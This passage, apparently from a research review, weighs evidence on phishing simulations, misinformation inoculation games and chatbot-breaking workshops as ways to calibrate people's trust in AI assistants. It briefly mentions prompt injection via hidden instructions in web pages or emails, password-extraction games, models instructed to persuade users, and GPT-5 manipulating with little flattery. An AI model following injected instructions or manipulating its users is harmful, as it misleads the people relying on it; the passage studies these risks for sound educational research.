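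The embedded lessons may have done so little partly because people spent so little time on them, as the table shows. Between 37% and 51% of the lessons ended immediately, although some of the recorded times of zero may come from browsers that blocked the timer. More than three-quarters lasted less than a minute. In one of the laboratory studies that had made this kind of training look promising, participants spent 15 minutes on it.

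People who had completed at least one quiz had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people in the quiz groups who hadn't completed one. But they had chosen to complete it, and people who finish a security quiz are probably more careful to begin with than people who close the page.

Ho and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation. If careful people simply complete whatever they are given, people who completed a page of advice should also have done better than people who didn't, but they did no better. This argument is reasonable but not strong. People only had to click a button at the bottom of the page to complete the advice, whereas they had to answer questions to complete the quiz, so completing the quiz may have been a better sign that someone was careful.

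### A lesson that may have backfired

An earlier trial had a more worrying result. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a large company whose business included logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. They were free to ignore it.

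The half who could get the training page clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. They also took 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6 per 100 emails), compared with 2,155 (about 3.7 per 100).

A questionnaire at the end of the trial suggested a possible reason. Among the people who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may therefore have expected someone else to catch their next mistake. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

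In the same trial, a short warning above the email worked much better than the lesson. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a longer one listing the reasons for suspicion. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so they were never wrong. People would take the warnings less seriously if a filter also put them on genuine emails.

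Members of the same team later tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues had a Swiss company send three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of those who entered a password saw the usual training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying they would have to do training if they failed again. The control group never found out they had failed.

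Among people who had been fooled at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the threatening email. The threatening email worked about as well as the training page, even though it didn't explain how to spot a scam. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little. The comparison rests on fewer than 300 people, so the content could still have some value. The threatening email was also more than a reminder, because it was copied to the person's manager.

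The results of the two trials may be consistent if reminders wear off. Lain and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect of such an exercise lasts 10 to 30 days. A reminder could therefore help when the next fake email arrives within a few weeks, but wear off between emails when eight are spread over 15 months. This doesn't explain why people did worse with the lesson in the longer trial, though a false sense of safety might.

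*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, used records from a large American university to follow 19,341 staff through 17 fake emails. People who had clicked on one email, and so had seen a lesson, clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this in two ways, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

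Everyone at the university who clicked got a lesson, so these records can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. The trial at UC San Diego Health could, and the lessons there helped slightly. Hydari and colleagues also examined transfer between tactics. They noted which tactics each email used, such as urgency or a claim to authority, and measured how many of them consecutive emails shared. In the version of their analysis that gave the 7.1 points, the figure was 4 points when the next email used entirely different tactics and 11 when it used the same ones.

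If people had learned to recognise the trick that fooled them, we would expect the opposite pattern. In Tensor Trust, players' repairs worked best against the attack that had beaten them. But those players rewrote their instructions once and the model applied them every time, while employees have to remember the lesson when they are busy. Each person may also be vulnerable to particular tactics in a way that one short lesson doesn't fix.

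### Compulsory lessons

If people ignore the lessons, employers could make them compulsory. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial of compulsory training with 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm. Nearly half watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly half did the same and then practised on sample emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the trial ended. Everyone received one fake phishing email within three months after the training.

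The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% in the control group. Trained employees reported the email to the security team 9.7% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the control group. Neither difference was significant, and the practice exercises made no significant difference either.

The paper's title claims more than the data support. With only 462 people in the control group, the 95% interval for the effect on clicking runs from a benefit of about 2 points to a harm of about 3.5, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. Training may also have helped with the most convincing emails, where its effect was 9 to 10 points more favourable than on easy ones. But probably fewer than 200 people in the control group received a convincing email, so another trial is needed to test this.

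The most favourable recent study is *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), in which Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January, before the lessons started, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

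That is a large improvement, but Tóth and colleagues don't describe an untrained group to compare it with. The share of recipients fooled ranged from zero for two of the emails to 36% for another, so a change in the mix of emails could account for some of the fall. Staff who get a fake email almost every month may also learn to recognise the tests.

They also report that people who failed and completed the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again. This figure seems to come from the fact that roughly 70% of those who failed once never did so again. Most of them wouldn't have done so anyway. Suppose that everyone gets ten emails, has a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the average for the year) and never learns anything. The share of people who fail only once, among those who fail at all, would be

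$$\frac{10\times 0.051\times 0.949^{9}}{1-0.949^{10}}\approx 0.78$$

So even if the lessons had no effect, we would expect 78% of the people who failed at all to have failed only once. The real figure is lower, probably because some people are easier to fool than others.

Companies that sell training publish similar before-and-after figures. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* repeats a claim by one of them, KnowBe4, that the share of staff likely to fall for a scam drops from about a third before training to 19% after three months of it. KnowBe4 also supplied the yearly course that made no detectable difference at UC San Diego Health.

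### Reading about scams or falling for one

The most relevant comparison for workshops is in *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), which tested written information about phishing, a simulated attack, and the two together on more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. The information and the simulated attack each substantially reduced the share of employees who gave away their password in a later test, and combining them worked no better than using one.

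This is encouraging for embedded training, but it casts doubt on the idea that people must experience a failure to learn from it. In the spacecraft simulation, operators who had experienced a failure did better than those who had only been warned, but at the ministry, reading worked as well as experience. Perhaps either was enough to remind people that scams exist, which would fit the finding that a threatening email worked about as well as a lesson.

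Research on security training as a whole has found similar results. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers, most of which report benefits. But many of the studies had small samples, and most weren't proper experiments. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies from Leiden University, which found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but that "changes in behaviour can only be observed minimally".

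### The best case for simulations

Averaging over a whole workforce understates how much embedded training helps the people it reaches. At UC San Diego Health, only people who clicked saw a lesson. About 10% of staff had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth, so in a typical month perhaps 30% had been shown one. If the lessons had no effect on the other 70%, an average benefit of 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points across all staff would mean roughly 4 to 6 points among those who had seen a lesson. That would be worthwhile, especially since most people closed the lesson within seconds.

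Defenders of simulations can also argue that companies should count reports instead of clicks, because one quick report lets a company block a scam email for everyone. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of staff reports of fake emails came within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same scam, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes.

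Staff kept reporting emails throughout the 15 months, and those who were told that their reports were correct reported more. The feedback may not explain all of the difference, because the comparison group included some people whose only reports had been mistaken. The company had also given everyone in the trial a button for reporting emails, so this is evidence for the button more than for the lesson. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, training didn't significantly increase reporting.

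Another argument for simulated phishing is that if the main benefit is a reminder that fades within weeks, a monthly test makes more sense than a yearly course. But Ho and colleagues found no further improvement among people who had completed several lessons. Those who had completed several pages of advice did worse, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get that many lessons.

Better lessons might achieve more. Hydari and colleagues found that people were hardly more likely to click again after lessons that covered emotions or rules of thumb and also urged them to report suspicious emails. Lessons that marked up the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than those that didn't. But each lesson went with one particular email, so it's hard to tell whether a lesson worked better or its email caught different people.

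None of this shows whether simulations improve people's judgement. A fake phishing email is always a scam, so a click rate measures only F, the share of wrong things that people accept. An employee who stopped opening email would get a perfect score. To find out whether d′ had risen, employers would also have to measure how often trained staff ignore or report genuine messages.

Such false alarms were common in the 15-month trial. Staff made 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 concerned harmless messages and 2,371 concerned spam or unwanted newsletters, leaving about 1,300 (18%) that could have been real attacks. The company could handle this volume because software sorted the reports, and its specialists had to look at only one or two a day. A person who doubts an assistant's answer usually has to check it alone.

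### Learning by attacking

Employees are the victims in all of these trials, whereas people who break a chatbot act as attackers. A closer parallel would be an experiment in which employees learned about phishing by writing the emails, but such experiments seem to be rare. The nearest case is the phishing email in *Cracking Aegis*, which most players clicked on, but that study had no comparison group. Misinformation games also have players act as manipulators, in the hope of inoculating them against manipulation.

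Universities have more experience with the attacker's role, since many computer security courses teach students to break into systems as well as protect them. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) compared teaching that includes attacks with purely defensive teaching. Mink and Greifeneder developed a way to measure students' knowledge of security and found "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". That is weak support, and it concerns what students knew rather than how safely they behaved.

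*Why You Should Start with the Offense* makes a stronger claim for teaching attack. It argues that attack and defence teach the same core concepts, but that attack is the better way to learn them and to produce professionals who keep learning. If the two do teach the same concepts, the advantage of attack lies mainly in motivation, as it does in games where people break chatbots. That advantage would then depend on whether learners enjoy attacking things, which security students presumably do more than the average office worker.

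Some courses combine the roles of attacker and defender. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes an assignment in which students write a program meant to enforce a security rule, attack one another's programs, and then receive a working attack that got past their own. Students have to explain a failure from both sides, and they can't easily attribute it to the attacker's cunning because the flaw is in their own code.

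Breaking into a program also teaches security students what they need to know to protect one, but getting a chatbot to reveal a password is much poorer practice for judging its answers. A closer equivalent would be the feedback exercise in which one player has a model argue for a right or wrong answer and another decides whether to believe it.

### Hostile strangers and invited assistants

The sender of a phishing email means harm and needs the reader to act, which leaves signs that training can teach people to spot, such as false urgency, an odd address or a request for a password. An assistant that gets a date wrong has no such aim, and the wrong date looks just like a correct one. Learning to ask "What does this person want from me?" therefore helps people catch phishing emails but does little to help them catch most of an assistant's mistakes.

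Being suspicious of emails is also less of a burden than being suspicious of an AI assistant's answers. Most emails are genuine, just as most of a good assistant's answers are right, but an employee who distrusts a link can usually go to the website directly and lose only a few seconds. A simple rule such as "never enter a password after following a link" prevents a lot of harm with little inconvenience. There is no such rule for an assistant, because users who reject its answer still need an answer.

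Both differences suggest that overtrust in assistants is harder to train away than clicking on scams. Embedded training also has advantages that a workshop can't match, because people receive it where they make the mistake, it covers the same kind of mistake, and they learn immediately that they were wrong. Even so, its average benefit in the best trial was between one and two percentage points.

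However, staff in that trial typically spent less than ten seconds on the lesson, while people at a workshop may spend an hour breaking a chatbot because they want to. The failure of a lesson that hardly anyone reads is weak evidence about one that holds people's attention. The yearly course may be a fairer comparison, because staff had to finish it, and it made no detectable difference. But people can click through a compulsory course without thinking, and it is much harder to try to break a chatbot that way.

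### Planting errors in everyday work

Employers could borrow the method by having their staff's AI assistant occasionally give a false answer on purpose. If a user accepted the answer, a message would tell them it was false and give the correct one before the error could do any damage. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software can add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then tell the screeners whether they spotted them.

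Planted errors would give users regular feedback on mistakes, which they hardly ever get now. If someone asks an assistant 100 questions a week, gets three wrong answers and recognises 40% of them, as in the imaginary workshop, they will notice about one error a week. One planted error a week would nearly double the number of failures they find out about. They would also learn during ordinary work, so they wouldn't have to carry lessons over from a game.

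Planting errors would also make the assistant less reliable. If the employer replaced one right answer in 100 with a false one, β*, the threshold for rejecting an answer, would fall from about 32 to 24, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad. People would be right to become more suspicious, but only because their employer had given them a worse tool. To keep people from blaming the assistant for the planted errors, the employer could count those errors separately and tell people how often the assistant is wrong on its own.

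The choice of errors matters just as much, because crude errors would teach people to spot crude errors, while real ones cluster in particular tasks, such as counting things in images. The best source would probably be wrong answers the assistant has already given the employer's staff. The employer should also count how many right answers people reject.

Most people in the phishing trials closed the lesson within seconds, so the message should fit on one line. Employers should also expect some trouble, even if they tell staff about the practice in advance. During the 15-month trial, the company cancelled a fake scam email written in the chief executive's name because it had caused confusion. A false answer about a contract or a medicine could do more harm if the correction came too late or the user had already passed the answer on, so planted errors belong only in work where someone can undo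 the damage.

A subtler danger is that users come to expect the correction. Some employees who fell for a fake email felt that the company was protecting them. Similarly, people who always see a message after accepting a planted error might assume an answer is right when no message appears, even though the assistant's real mistakes never trigger one.

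## Games where players spread misinformation to learn to spot it

Players of a misinformation game do the manipulating, unlike staff in a phishing test. They run a fake news site or a disinformation campaign, and the designers hope this will make them harder to fool with the same tricks. Tests of these games have involved tens of thousands of people, so they provide the best evidence on whether playing the attacker protects anyone.

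### Inoculation theory

The games are based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He thought people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a virus through vaccination. According to Tech4Humanity Lab (2025), his early work involved college students and "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people rarely have to defend them. People therefore have little practice at answering attacks on these beliefs.

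An inoculation starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead people. The warning should make them feel threatened and therefore motivated to resist. They then see a weakened form of the misleading argument and learn or work out why it is wrong.

In passive inoculation, people read an argument and a refutation that someone else has written, while in active inoculation they produce the material themselves. McGuire's 1961 paper compared the two forms, and compared people's resistance to arguments they had practised on with their resistance to new ones. Misinformation games use the active form and teach general techniques instead of refuting particular claims, so a player who has invented one conspiracy theory should find it easier to recognise others.

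Feeling threatened may matter less than inoculation theory suggests. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports a randomised trial of a five-day game that made players better at recognising misinformation. What they learned about persuasion helped explain the improvement, but how threatened they felt did not. Workshop organisers who hope to put people on their guard with a shocking chatbot failure may therefore be relying on the weaker part of the theory.

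### How Bad News works

The best-known game is *Bad News*, by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge. More than a million people have played it, according to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025).

The player becomes a "fake news tycoon" with a news site and a social media account. At each step, the player chooses what to post, and two meters show the number of followers and the site's credibility. The game rewards choices that fit the current level's technique and steers the player back after other choices. If credibility drops to zero, the player loses.

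The game takes about 15 minutes and has six levels, each with a badge for one technique: impersonating people, stirring up emotions, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling. *Go Viral!* is a related five-minute game about COVID-19, and in *Harmony Square* the player disrupts a peaceful town during an election campaign.

### The first results and a reanalysis

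In their first large test, published in 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden asked about 14,000 players to rate the reliability of five headlines from 1 to 7, before and after playing. Ratings of the three false headlines fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones changed by at most 0.04. This looked like result B, in which people reject more wrong answers but no more right ones.

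The true headlines that players rated were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, point out that players already rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average, and a game was unlikely to make anyone doubt them. The false headlines were much more obscure, such as one announcing that a season of *Game of Thrones* would be delayed by a salary dispute. An evaluation of a chatbot workshop would have the same flaw if the assistant's right answers were all things that participants already knew.

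A later experiment had a control group. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had about half of nearly 200 people play *Bad News* and the rest play *Tetris*. They found that *Bad News* made people better at spotting misinformation techniques in 18 false headlines, and more confident. Participants also rated three true headlines, which were about as obscure as the false ones, but the paper does not include those ratings.

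Modirrousta-Galian and Higham put the true headlines back in. To measure discrimination, they used the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The AUC suits seven-point ratings and, unlike d′, it doesn't assume that people's impressions of true and false headlines follow bell curves of equal width. For response bias, they used

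$$B''_D=\frac{(1-H)(1-F)-HF}{(1-H)(1-F)+HF}$$

H is the share of true headlines that a person rates at or above a given point on the scale, and F is the same share for false headlines. The result runs from −1, for someone who believes everything, to 1, for someone who believes nothing. It is then averaged over the points of the scale.

| | People | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
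| *Bad News*, first study (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, Basol and colleagues | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Tetris*, Basol and colleagues | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, volunteers in the game (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

In the experiment by Basol and colleagues, people who played *Bad News* didn't get significantly better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they became clearly more inclined to reject both kinds. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then combined 13 sets of results from five papers. The ability to tell true from false improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players of these games and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The tendency to reject headlines grew by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the control groups (p = 0.012).

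False headlines can lose more credibility than true ones simply because people have become more suspicious. The game's creators had seen this pattern and taken it as a sign of better judgement. Suppose someone believes 90% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. If they become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, so that their d′ stays the same, they might believe 78% of true headlines and 31% of false ones. Their belief in false headlines would have fallen by 19 points and their belief in true ones by only 12.

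Players' suspicion seems to grow more when they are less sure to begin with. In another study of *Bad News*, players became more suspicious of a set of ambiguous headlines, while their ratings of an easier set hardly changed. If chatbot workshops work the same way, they will make people doubt right answers mostly on subjects they know little about, where they most need help.

Other researchers got similar results with new data. In Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, four teams of psychology students each repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues, using more true tweets. All four teams found that the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones, so it made players more distrustful in general.

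A modest improvement in discrimination is still quite possible, because the reanalysis's figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for the games' advantage over the control groups.

### Adding feedback on true headlines

Roozenbeek and van der Linden, working with Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, responded by adding a short exercise to the end of the games (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, 2024). Players judge four or five headlines and learn whether their answers were right. Some of the headlines are genuine, and players who call one of these misleading get a warning not to be too sceptical.

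The table shows how average reliability ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 7, between the start and end of the games.

| | Misleading posts | Real news | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square*, no feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square*, feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News*, no feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News*, feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

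Without feedback, players lost nearly as much trust in real news as in misleading posts, as the critics had found. With feedback, they trusted real news more and misleading posts less. A general increase in suspicion or in trust could not explain both changes.

Players with and without feedback took part in different weeks, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Leder and colleagues also ran two randomised experiments, with 191 and 312 people. A week after playing *Bad News*, people who had received feedback rated real news higher than people who had only played. They also rated misleading posts lower, though this difference wasn't clear in one of the second experiment's three feedback groups. The test used posts they hadn't received feedback on, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

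The improvement in *Bad News* was small when the researchers measured it with signal detection methods. In three groups of players who received feedback, the ability to tell misinformation from real news rose by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 in *Harmony Square*. Because nobody received the feedback without playing a game first, the feedback alone could explain the improvement, especially since people who talked to an unreliable language model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to doubt it only when they saw the correct answers.

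Leder and colleagues also think the critics exaggerate the harm. They argue that someone who rates a true headline 6 out of 7 instead of 6.5 still believes it, and that there is no evidence that a humorous game makes people distrust true information in general. They cite British research in which vaccine uptake was lower in regions where people were more susceptible to fake news, but had no clear link with belief in real news. This is a reasonable defence of a game about headlines, since people can ignore most headlines without losing anything, but it is less reassuring about AI assistants, because their users need an answer.

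### The latest evidence

The most favourable result so far comes from *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall.

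In the newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says this moved him back towards believing that inoculation works. But he notes that all 33 experiments come from the same extended group of researchers, including van der Linden. If their test headlines share a flaw, such as unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, adding more experiments doesn't remove it. He also points to independent data from Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

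The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A small improvement in discrimination would show up among 37,000 people but could easily go unnoticed in the smaller set of experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed. Sample size would not explain the disagreement about suspicion, which probably depends on the headlines and on whether players get feedback.

The most impressive single result for *Bad News* comes from a study by Iyengar and colleagues, in which 1,002 Indian adults improved their discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested this by giving the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, about half of them in the reverse order. Neither discrimination (a change of 0.04 standard deviations) nor bias (0.10) changed significantly.

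Even people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve, so an easier second set doesn't explain the earlier result very well either. Each set contained only two true headlines, which makes any measure of how well people told true headlines from false ones unreliable. The experiment was also too small to rule out an improvement of the size Simchon and colleagues may have detected.

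Another new trial, *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, compared a version of *Cranky Uncle*, a game about science denial, with a video about climate change. It found no clinically significant difference in attitudes to vaccines, trust in institutions or ability to recognise misinformation.

People may be too sceptical to begin with, as in the experiments on AI advice that Berger and colleagues combined. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. In 203 of 303 comparisons, people made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

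### Attackers and defenders in the same game

*Bad Vaxx*, a game about vaccine misinformation, comes in two versions that teach the same four techniques. Each technique has its own character, such as Ann McDotal, who tells emotional stories, and Dr Forge, a fake expert. In the "evil" version, the player becomes the characters' apprentice and helps them spread misinformation. In the "good" version, the player tries to defeat them.

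*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) tested the good and evil versions of the game against a control group in three randomised experiments with 2,326 Americans. Participants rated how manipulative various posts were. The good version widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and honest posts by 0.31 standard deviations, and the evil version widened it by 0.16.

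The defenders did better on this measure than players of the other version in all three experiments, though the difference was not significant in any single experiment. Averaging the three differences, weighted by their precision, gives the defenders an advantage of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale (p ≈ 0.006). In two of the experiments, the defenders also made significantly better choices about which posts they would share.

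These gaps are differences between average ratings, so suspicion could inflate them. That seems unlikely for the defenders, who rated honest posts as slightly less manipulative than the control group did in all three experiments. The attackers rated honest posts as slightly more manipulative in all three, but the differences were not significant.

This is the most direct test of whether learners benefit from playing the attacker, and playing the defender worked at least as well. Appel and colleagues suggest that playing the attacker might make people uncomfortable and so more motivated to resist manipulation, but also that people might find the defender's role more natural and pay more attention.

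Other studies compare playing a game with simply looking at the material. In 2021, Basol and colleagues assigned people to play *Go Viral!*, read a series of infographics or play *Tetris*. *Go Viral!* and the infographics both made people rate false posts as more manipulative, but only *Go Viral!* also made them more suspicious of true ones. A week later, *Go Viral!* players were no longer more suspicious of true posts but still rated false ones as more manipulative, while the infographics' effect had faded.

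That is some evidence that people remember a game better. But the posts in the later test were easier, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that *Tetris* players' discrimination had also improved by then. The misinformation game may have contributed little to its players' improvement.

*Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) also compared *Bad News* with learning from examples, in which people practise telling true headlines from false ones. Before a final test, Americans played *Bad News*, practised with examples (with or without game elements), or did neither. Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of this experiment lists no significant effect on how well people told true news from false.

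The strongest argument for games may be that people choose to play them. Leder and colleagues argue that researchers should count this as a success in itself, because few people would volunteer to rate headlines and read corrections.

### Fading and booster sessions

Any benefit fades within weeks unless people get reminders. Maertens and colleagues (2021) tested *Bad News* players several times and found that they still gave false headlines lower ratings after 13 weeks. In a second experiment, players took no test between the first day and the ninth week, and by then the effect was negligible. The repeated tests in the first experiment had apparently served as reminders, as threatening emails and training pages seem to do in simulated phishing.

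Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed these experiments and found that players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones hadn't improved significantly at any point. Players instead became more inclined to doubt all headlines, an effect that lasted 13 weeks in one experiment and wore off in the other.

Researchers have since tried deliberate boosters. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes a five-minute version of *Bad News* for people who have already played the full game. They choose three techniques to review and use them in a new chapter. Neuroscience News reports that how long the protection lasted depended on how well people remembered the original lesson, that reminders helped them remember, and that texts, videos and games all worked. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation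 Last Longer*, more people dropped out of the game experiments than the researchers expected, which makes the evidence from them weaker than planned.

The researchers in those game experiments judged success by how people rated posts that used a misinformation technique, so a booster that only renewed people's suspicion would also count as a success. Organisers of chatbot workshops should check that the first session improved people's judgement before they add refresher sessions. Otherwise, they may just be renewing general distrust every few weeks.

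### Whose tricks players learn

In *Bad News*, players practise tricks that real manipulators will later use on them. A player who has earned the conspiracy badge can recognise a conspiracy theory on social media the next day. But someone who gets a chatbot to reveal a password by asking for it as a poem learns a trick that people use on chatbots, which won't help them recognise a chatbot's wrong answer about train times.

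Manipulation techniques aren't a reliable guide even to which news is false. Seabrooke and colleagues note that reputable newspapers also published highly polarised coverage, so a polarised story isn't necessarily false. They suggest that *Bad News* fails to improve people's ability to tell true news from false partly for this reason, and partly because the game pays little attention to recognising true news. Learning to spot manipulation, like learning to spot phishing, also does little to help people catch an assistant's ordinary mistakes.

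The lessons should carry over better when an assistant really is trying to manipulate its user. People who had learned to recognise its tactics in a game might have less need for a display like DISARM, which labels manipulative messages. But GPT-5 succeeded with so little flattery that a short list of tricks would probably miss a lot of manipulation.

Unlike playing *Bad News*, attacking a chatbot also teaches people that a stranger can hide instructions in a web page or an email to make an assistant summarize it misleadingly. People who have hijacked a chatbot with a line of text therefore have a reason to be more careful with its summary of an unfamiliar page than with a calculation.

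Players may even recognise some of their tricks in their own everyday questions. Organisers could borrow the idea of badges from *Bad News* and award one for slipping in a false premise, such as that Freud feared spiders, and another for hinting at the desired answer. Players would then have a name for the mistake when they were about to make it, and could rephrase the question.

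## A trial that would test a model-breaking workshop

One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues wanted schools to make red teaming compulsory, to teach children not to trust AI blindly. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) lists what a proper test of a similar idea would need: random assignment to lessons, a validated measure of how well people's trust matches an AI's reliability, a delayed follow-up of what people do, and a test of whether resistance to one kind of failure transfers to others.

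### Must people experience the failure?

Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, thinks learners go through three phases. At first they are impressed and accept what the AI tells them. Then one of its failures hurts them, for example by embarrassing them with an invented citation. Finally, they learn to decide task by task whether to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. He argues that instruction alone can't replace the second phase, because students who have only heard about false answers resist them less than students who have fallen for one.

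His evidence comes from an online programming course with 57 students. One student let an AI design a whole application, which then gave wrong results during a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating", and from then on designed the structure without AI and tested the code that AI wrote. Another student asked an AI about a statistical method and got lavish praise, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic flaw. That student began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

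Komissarov admits that these observations are informal and that he may have noticed mainly the cases that fit his theory. He had no control group and no validated measure of trust. Both students also ran into errors in their own work, not by attacking the AI, and found out only because a demonstration or a classmate exposed the error. Their stories support letting people encounter ordinary mistakes, with feedback, more than they support jailbreaking.

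Inoculation theory also supports Komissarov less than he suggests. McGuire distinguished supportive defences, which strengthen a belief without showing people any attack on it, from refutational ones, which show people an attack and how to answer it. Refutational defences usually work better. Komissarov counts telling students about AI's mistakes as supportive, but a text can be refutational if it shows a convincing false answer and explains what is wrong with it. Most of the older experiments on inoculation had people read such material, so they can't show that reading is inadequate. A meta-analysis he cites also found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, although he considers the sting of failure essential.

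Komissarov claims that producing misinformation protects people better than passive exposure to it, and cites *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), the first large test of the game *Bad News*. That test compared volunteers before and after they played and had no group that was passively exposed to misinformation, so it can't support the claim.

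A few written sentences can also achieve more than his argument implies. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that such models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. Without this warning, people's views moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced the movement by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%) and had no significant effect on trust in generative AI. Telling people which way the model would argue didn't add any detectable protection.

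But people read the warning just before the conversation, and Orchinik and Rand didn't test them again later. The model's task was always to persuade, so the warning might have made people resist good advice too. The result shows that instruction can help, but no group learned from experience, and only a direct comparison could show whether experience helps more.

### Four ways to spend an hour

A trial could randomly assign people to one of four sessions, each lasting an hour:

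- **Breaking a model.** Participants try to make a chatbot reveal a password, then try to make it state falsehoods or get sums wrong.
- **A hands-on lesson without attack.** Participants predict how well the same chatbot will handle ordinary requests, try them and judge the answers, much as the French pupils did.
- **Reading.** Participants read conversations from the first group in which the chatbot failed, with an explanation of each failure.
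- **An unrelated task.** Participants learn to use a spreadsheet, for example.

Giving the readers the attackers' own conversations lets both groups see the same failures. If the attackers later do better, it is because they caused the failures or enjoyed themselves more, not because they saw worse mistakes. All three AI groups should also learn the correct answers. Otherwise, one group might do better only because it knew them.

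The fourth session shouldn't mention AI. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell among both LLMimic players and video viewers because the game and the video each discussed AI's limitations. If a comparison group also learns about those limitations, the trial can understate the workshop's effect.

### Work with hidden errors

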